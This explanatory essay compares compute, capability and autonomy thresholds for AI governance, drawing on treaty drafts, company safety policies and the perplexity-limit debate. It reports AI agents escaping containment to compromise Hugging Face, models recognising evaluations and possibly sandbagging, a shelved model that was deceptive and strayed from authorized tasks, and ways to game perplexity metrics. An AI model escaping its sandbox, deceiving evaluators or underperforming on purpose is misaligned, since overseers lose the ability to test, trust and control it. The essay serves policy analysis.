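*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning all AI development above an agreed amount of compute. The most detailed proposal of this kind is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability nobody could safely test for. The researchers would prefer to limit models' abilities rather than their training compute, but they think nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

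Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The researchers estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, so the ceiling, like Witkoff's line against Iranian enrichment, would be imposed after it had already been crossed. The draft would let owners keep using their existing models but not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

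The draft would also give governments 120 days to bring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At an optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could not easily exceed the ceiling.

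A government that suspects a breach would first complain to the suspected country, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The treaty's council could then order extra monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on data centers, and states could take them even against countries that never joined the treaty. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the attack as a pretext for regime change. Trump's address at the start of the 2026 campaign against Iran would have been hard to reconcile with the rule on regime change.

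Scher and colleagues drew several provisions from nuclear treaties and tightened some of them. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, rather than the ninety days required by the NPT, and first surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The draft also drops the second condition that has protected Japan, since unauthorized training above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". American allies and rivals alike would be in breach at 10^24 FLOP.

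The draft is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would at first be the council's only members, and it could act only by consensus, so either could block a surprise inspection of its own territory or a ruling against itself. Each would instead rely on its own intelligence. The draft lets a single state take protective action on "credible evidence", and the council would review the action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues list the 2025 strikes on Iran among their precedents. Those strikes show that states will use force against a dangerous program, but neither attacker faced a rival as powerful as itself. The researchers acknowledge that no government currently has the political will for such a treaty.

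### What outsiders can see

Compute, like fissile material, depends on equipment that is hard to hide. Few companies can make advanced chips, and frontier training takes thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data center with 100,000 H100 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that a cluster of fewer than 100 would be difficult to find.

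Analysts outside government can already do some of this. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, follows one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. The analysts dated the start of work to October 2023. They judged from satellite images that the first building was running by June 2025, because its cooling fan blades were blurred. Nine months later, water vapor above the cooling towers suggested it was still running. A second building had moving fans and parked cars in May 2026, and a third had started by August. The analysts estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100s and its power use at 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes the group's November 2026 calculation that the site had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

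The images gave the analysts only part of this. They also needed to know which chips Huawei had, how many were available and how full the racks were, and they took some of that from company disclosures and other published reports. A government building a secret site would publish nothing. The Horinger estimate is therefore good evidence that outsiders can measure a large site when its owner isn't hiding it, but weaker evidence that they could measure a secret one.

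Satellites also cannot show what the chips are doing. Spinning fans show that the chips are hot, but chips heat up both when training a new model and when answering users' questions with an old one. An inspector can sample uranium and measure how far a plant has enriched it, even months later, but nobody can measure how many operations went into a model by examining the finished product. Inspectors would therefore need the developer's records or would have to be there during training.

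They would also have to arrive early. If all the chips at Horinger worked on a single run at half their rated speed, they would pass the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours and 10^26 in two weeks. Colossus 2 would pass 10^26 in about a day. No real run would be so efficient, but even at a tenth of that speed Horinger would pass the ceiling in 35 hours, before the deadline for acknowledging a complaint. The draft deals with this by requiring approval before a run starts. If the developer reports its plans honestly, this gives regulators a warning that they would not get from testing a finished model.

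The comparison with uranium is weaker because chips have ordinary civilian uses. Governments can treat a stock of highly enriched uranium as suspicious, but no grade of chip is suspicious in itself. The chips that could train a forbidden model also run chatbots and scientific research, which Scher and colleagues want to continue. One safeguard they discuss is connecting the chips with slow cables, which would let them run existing models but make training a new one impractical with 2025 methods. That safeguard may not last. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer updates between machines than other training does, so it is easier to spread across separate sites.

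### A fixed line after two years

Critics raised their main objection to compute lines early. In 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes both passages. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year as a first filter. They argued that training compute is easy to measure and known to the developer in advance, so regulators can use it to pick models for closer review and then choose precautions on other grounds. The two positions are compatible, because a first filter can be useful even if its errors often create unnecessary paperwork, while a threshold in a treaty that authorizes bombing data centers must track danger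 closely.

Since then researchers have tried to measure how fast the relationship changes. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

In February 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, gave a best guess of 10 for g, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 from the falling price of using models whose designs are public, after allowing for cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reached its figure by finding the models that had attained each level of ability with the least compute, and measuring how quickly that minimum fell.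 Suppose that reaching some dangerous ability takes exactly 10^26 FLOP today, or 10^24. Two years later it would take:

| Yearly reduction | Estimate | Instead of 10^26 FLOP | Instead of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Epoch AI, low end | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| 50 times | Epoch AI, high end | 4 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^20 |
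| 60 times | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

If the best guess is right, in two years a developer could match the ability of a model trained at California's line today with a hundredth of the compute, and would have nothing to report. The treaty's ceiling would be even less effective, because a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22, which 16 H100s in an undeclared building could deliver in a week. A better bomb design can also reduce the amount of uranium needed, but not by a factor of a hundred every two years.

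Nobody knows the rate well. The published estimates that Ho collected ranged from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year, and he called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Researchers often have to guess how much compute went into a model, and developers can tune models to do well on the tests used to compare them.

Small developers may also benefit less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16, and the paper's extrapolation to 10^23 puts it above 20,000 times. If that is right, a developer limited to small runs would miss much of the gain, and a compute ceiling would slow the algorithmic progress that erodes the ceiling. *Compute Requirements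 for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that researchers also need compute to discover and test better algorithms. But the 20,000 figure is extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. Ho also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty tries to slow progress by banning research into more efficient training and better AI chips. It also lets the treaty's technical staff lower the compute ceiling immediately for thirty days, after which the council must agree to keep it lower. A ban on research is much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them, but concede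 that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach. Warhead design is hard to detect for the same reason, since a few people can do it on ordinary computers.

### Computing that the lines leave out

Algorithmic progress would make a training-compute line less effective even if every developer honestly reported all the compute it covers. Developers can also make models more capable with compute that the line doesn't cover.

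The most important kind is inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions after training. Models can now spend a long time reasoning about a problem, or try it many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing legal thresholds and found that none attaches any duty to inference. It gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. The second model would be far below the California line. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests combining the two in a score:

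score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Here a and b are weights that somebody would have to choose. If they were equal, a hundredfold cut in training compute could be offset by using a hundred times more compute when the model is run. The score is probably a better guide to ability than training compute alone, but a worse trigger. A developer knows the total training compute once training ends, but each user decides how long the model works on a problem, so the same model could be below the line in one use and above it in another.

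The laws handle reinforcement learning better, because California and New York count the compute used for it. But reinforcement learning has weakened the link between total compute and ability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 analysis which found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it had put more effort into later training on a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two models by compute would have given GPT-4.5 more scrutiny.

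Distillation leaves a larger gap. A developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's ability without repeating the training. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. An earlier text from New York's legislators, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also covered models distilled from one above the line, but the amended definition doesn't mention them. The loophole is limited because someone has to train the large model first, and that run would cross the line, but the small model's developer might be another company in another country.

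Scher and colleagues want a treaty soon partly because, once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would have to control the use of chips as well as training, which would be more intrusive and harder to verify. Unlike uranium, a trained model is also easy to copy. In August 2025, the researchers thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much.

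### Raising the line or lowering it

Regulators disagree about which way an outdated line should move. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the EU's line raised to spare their own companies the burden. The Commission can change that line without new legislation. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to single out the few most advanced developers, because their computing power keeps growing. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

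A compute line meant to mark a dangerous level of ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that it cannot keep falling forever, since no government could monitor compute if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophic model. A limit on what a model can do, measured for example by perplexity (how well it predicts text), would not need lowering as training became more efficient. One compute line can't rise as the industry uses more compute and also fall as dangerous models need less, so legislators who want both need two lines or a different measure.

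California's legislators wanted their law to keep covering the most advanced models. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definition so that it still does. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on all three criteria. The legislators also wrote in the law that less advanced models, or models from smaller companies, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

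## AI lines drawn at measured capability

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a stated duty applies, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Thresholds based on training compute can miss a dangerous model, and by late 2026 they were already missing some of the best ones. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, below California's threshold. A threshold set at the ability to help someone build a biological weapon would still apply to them.

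Most capability thresholds are in policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. If a company finds that its model has crossed a threshold, its policy requires it to add safeguards or delay the model. Nobody has threatened a company with force for crossing one.

### A danger, a test and a safeguard

An AI company first names a danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company then tests its models for that ability and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls these promises "if-then" commitments.

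To test whether a model helps with biological weapons, evaluators can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. If 5 out of 50 succeed without the model and 20 out of 50 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate from 10 to 40 percent. The company must decide how large a rise puts a model over the line, but a rise of 30 points is not meaningfully different from one of 29. The threshold score may therefore be as arbitrary as a limit on uranium enrichment, even though the danger it represents is salient.

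OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it explained that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In biology and chemistry, High capability requires security controls and, before outside release, protections against misuse, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

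Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of every threshold or already had the stricter safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing practical difficulties. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one.

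Each company writes its own thresholds and judges its own results. OpenAI also says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its red line could weaken when competition makes it hardest to keep.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI has defined a cyber threshold, tested models against it, and responded to the result. Under its 2025 framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. OpenAI rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

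In 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a newer model. It announced this the next day, whereas the public waited much longer to learn of Iran's uranium enriched to 84 percent.

The wording resembles the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity. Both apply when the danger cannot be ruled out, so uncertainty is a reason to act. Anthropic had applied the same rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards although it had not established that the model needed them. Reagan applied the opposite rule to Pakistan's benefit when he kept certifying that the country had no bomb while the evidence was ambiguous.

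In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, listed the company's recent changes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI had isolated its most advanced research more strongly, expanded monitoring during training and tests, and clarified when staff must raise concerns. It monitored everything its Astra model did, including the model's written reasoning. Before wider use of Astra inside the company, it also required an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Lehane presented these steps as a response to growing capabilities in general, so it is unclear how many of them followed from the cyber finding.

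*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. Reagan's 1984 letter to Zia similarly left the response unspecified.

In August, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then took the more drastic step of pausing parts of its most advanced development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then the accident had already caused the sort of harm that a threshold is supposed to prevent.

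### When models outgrow the tests or recognize them

A company can use a test to rule out a danger only while its models fail it. Once they pass, the company needs a harder test. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this cycle in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, which leaves little room for legitimate improvement, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

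The cycle has since shortened. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve every environment in it and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard setup. If a company had set a threshold at 80 percent, the model would have crossed it only on the adapted setup.

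Tests for dangerous abilities can become too easy for new models, just as tests of general ability such as MMLU and ARC-AGI-3 can. When every new model gets nearly full marks on the questions about viruses, the company can no longer use the test to rule out danger, but it still does not know whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, has warned that capability tests are "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

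Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The institute also found that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, so testers cannot rely on that reasoning to tell whether a model suspects a test.

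A model's awareness that it is being tested affects tests of ability and tests of behavior differently. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability, whether or not it knew about the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI listed sandbagging in 2025 as a risk it was still learning to measure. In a test of behavior, even a good result is doubtful, because the model may act differently when it thinks nobody is watching. An enrichment plant cannot deliberately underperform, although its operators can hide uranium from inspectors.

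### What perplexity measures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This measure depends less on writing good tests. Developers take it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and before reinforcement learning.

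The model reads a text it has not seen and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a text has three tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

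OpenAI measured 13 of its models on code from its own collection that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the first model with the mathematics results, and Pachocki's range is close to 2.

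In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. A committee choosing a limit at 0.70 would therefore have much less time to prepare safeguards than the older data suggested. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI admits its sample of text was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the acceleration might be an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

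### The proposal for agreed limits

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman thought shared rules would keep cautious companies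 from falling behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until that limit is set, there is no red line to cross. Perplexity also does not compare a model with people, so someone would have to decide which score corresponds to which margin over human ability.

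A perplexity limit stays useful as training becomes more efficient, and it might also help with dangers that nobody has identified. Pachocki wrote that he did not know what abilities would appear next and that developers might not be testing for them. A company can't set a threshold for a specific ability, as it can for biology, if it hasn't thought of that ability. It could still stop at a chosen perplexity score and examine the model.

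The drawback of using the score is that it does not correspond to any particular danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit at a score of 0.70 would be a precaution, much like a limit on a rival's uranium stock when nobody knows how little uranium the rival's bomb design needs.

### Kaplan's three objections

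Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Faisal's main objection was that the measure misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The figures below are from his account.

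| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length, which a perplexity limit would not have slowed.

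Pachocki had acknowledged this problem, and his phrase "other measurements" allows for a remedy. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tried to estimate the size of the problem using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially if the limit led companies to put all their effort into later training.

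Kaplan also objected that developers could cheat by changing their training to worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an extreme hypothetical case in which a very capable model never uses the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

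Cheating could be subtler than that. Suppose a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 learned to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a billion. That token would add 20.7 to the sum for those hundred tokens and raise the average to 0.90, about the same as GPT-4's. An auditor who looked at the individual probabilities would notice such a crude change, but might not notice a small one spread across the whole text. Auditors would have to detect a model that was better than it looked, much as inspectors in Iran had to watch for uranium missing from the count.

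Companies could also get different results without cheating, because they divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, the first model gave the whole text a probability of 1/64. If the same text had six tokens instead of three, the model's perplexity would be 2, not 4. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of words or characters instead would fix this fairly easily, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make a shared set of texts. Nobody has made one yet, and Kaplan says that outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves.

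Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Iran responded similarly to Netanyahu's limit by installing more centrifuges. The AI case may be worse because the unrestricted activity could be more dangerous than the restricted one.

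Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit barred them from using, so progress could catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted or one company broke it. They still favor the proposal because it would gain time and companies could add other limits later.

Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The objections are stronger against using perplexity as the only trigger than against publishing it. By Kaplan's account, a low loss implies a minimum level of ability, so a falling loss is a useful early warning, even though a high loss does not mean a model is safe.

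### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI has shown that a company can hold to a standard even when that means giving up a planned release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

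OpenAI was judging its own product and had a commercial reason to pass it. Reagan's administration was in a similar position with Pakistan, and passed it every year. OpenAI did give up a planned release, but only one, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The case is therefore limited evidence of what the company would do if failing a model meant falling a year behind its competitors.

The standard that held was also an alignment standard, which tests what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, as a capability threshold would. Governments draw a similar distinction between Japan's ability to build a bomb and its intentions. OpenAI shelved the model for its behavior, not for being too capable, and a better-behaved model with the same abilities might have passed. Models' ability to recognize tests weakens alignment standards most, because a deceptive model has to behave well only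 during the evaluation.

### Testing a rival's model

A capability threshold works best when the company that set it also holds the model. The company can test the model repeatedly, inspect its training data, compare versions and delay its release while it decides.

A red line drawn at measured capability gives late warning, because a company can confirm what a model can do only by testing it once it exists. Loss roughly predicts how strong a model will be after pretraining, and the company can test unfinished versions during training. But a surprising ability may appear between two tests, or only after later training, and a model with that ability may have been on the company's servers for weeks before anyone discovers it. The company can still withhold the model from the public, but it also has to prevent theft and monitor how its own staff use it.

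A foreign government has none of this access, and samples taken outside a data center can't reveal what the model inside is able to do. If a rival publishes its model, anyone can test it, but by then anyone can also copy it. If the rival keeps the model secret, other governments might learn about it from spies or from what the model does, such as an unusually sophisticated cyberattack, but that evidence might arrive only after the harm has occurred.

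Outsiders have difficulty measuring the capability of a company's best model, even when the company publishes a lot. The most advanced system in Anthropic's loss data was an unreleased model it used internally. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies to check figures on such models. Companies can agree to this, and a government can require it of companies on its own territory. To apply the same threshold to a rival state, the government would need the rival's permission to place auditors there, and the auditors would need to know that the rival had shown them its best model. Without that access, the government could estimate the rival's computing power but not what its models could do.

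## AI lines drawn at autonomy and self-improvement

Training compute and test scores are indirect signs of a possible loss of human control over AI, which many researchers fear most. An autonomy threshold is set closer to that event, at AI systems that act, copy themselves or improve AI without human direction. Most of the debate concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. If each generation builds the next one faster, people may not have time to check any of them.

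### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together AI scientists from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five red lines, published in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the first, an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies as well as new systems of "similar or greater abilities". The other four concern seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out damaging cyberattacks, and misleading designers or regulators about any of these.

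The words "be able to" make ability the trigger, so a system that could copy itself unaided would be over the line even if it had never done so. The World Economic Forum (2025) listed a similar red line, "engaging in unauthorized self-replication", but a system crosses that one only when it makes the copy. The difference is the same as that between a capability line and a possession line for a bomb. Testers can look for the ability in a sealed environment before any harm occurs, whereas they can detect a violation of the ban on the behavior only after an AI has made a copy, which somebody must then find.

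The word "assistance" is harder to apply. Suppose a company's directors approve a research program that AI agents then carry out alone. This breaks the Beijing rule if the rule is read literally, because the directors approved the work but no one assisted with it. But if an employee chooses the goal on Monday and reads the results on Friday, the company could argue that a person had assisted.

The scientists asked for regulation to enforce their lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of compute or capability, and countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules inadequate. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, whereas in most nuclear cases the accuser had to show that a rival had crossed one. The statement contains no threat of force. Another joint statement by Chinese and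 Western scientists, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, says that crossing a red line should "mandate immediate termination" of the AI and all its copies.

Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity has since written that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The officials' enthusiasm and the standards body's warning do not commit China to a limit.

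Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, during a session of the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), calls these "do-not-cross" limits. The signatories suggested some possible limits, including a ban on the autonomous replication of AI systems, according to *Global call for AI red lines*, an encyclopedia entry on the campaign. But they did not decide which limits to set. That probably made the call easier to sign, just as the US Senate could agree almost unanimously in 2012 to oppose an Iranian "capability" that nobody had defined.

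### Company thresholds for automated research

AI companies have had to be more specific, because their staff must decide whether a particular model has crossed the line. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this can be either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

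The second sign is easy to measure but comes late. OpenAI's example of the faster pace was four weeks per generation, so if the company waited three months to confirm that pace, it would be three generations past the model that crossed the line. The first sign could come earlier, but somebody would have to judge whether an agent was superhuman at research.

In 2025 Anthropic's policy set a threshold at the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A model that reached it needed stronger protection against theft and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Google DeepMind set a threshold at the point where a model's help led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", and recommended tighter security above it. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI's framework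 called for a halt to development until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

The ability to replace a junior researcher and the ability to speed up a laboratory are different thresholds. A model could replace a junior researcher without speeding up the laboratory if senior staff or computing power were the bottleneck. It could also speed up the laboratory greatly without being able to replace any one employee. Two companies using different thresholds might therefore disagree about whether the same model had crossed the line.

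### Where *Superintelligence Strategy* puts the trigger

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a much harsher response to self-improvement. They argue that the United States and China will not allow each other to gain overwhelming power through AI, or to lose control of it while trying. A state that seeks such power can expect its rivals to disable the project, first through spying and hidden tampering, then, if those fail, through open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

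Hendrycks and colleagues place the trigger before a rival has superintelligence, because sabotage would be too late once the rival has it. Their most definite marker is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development with no people involved, unlike today's AI-assisted research. They describe a hypothetical AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, so that 10,000 copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of it would take a year. They think anyone who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

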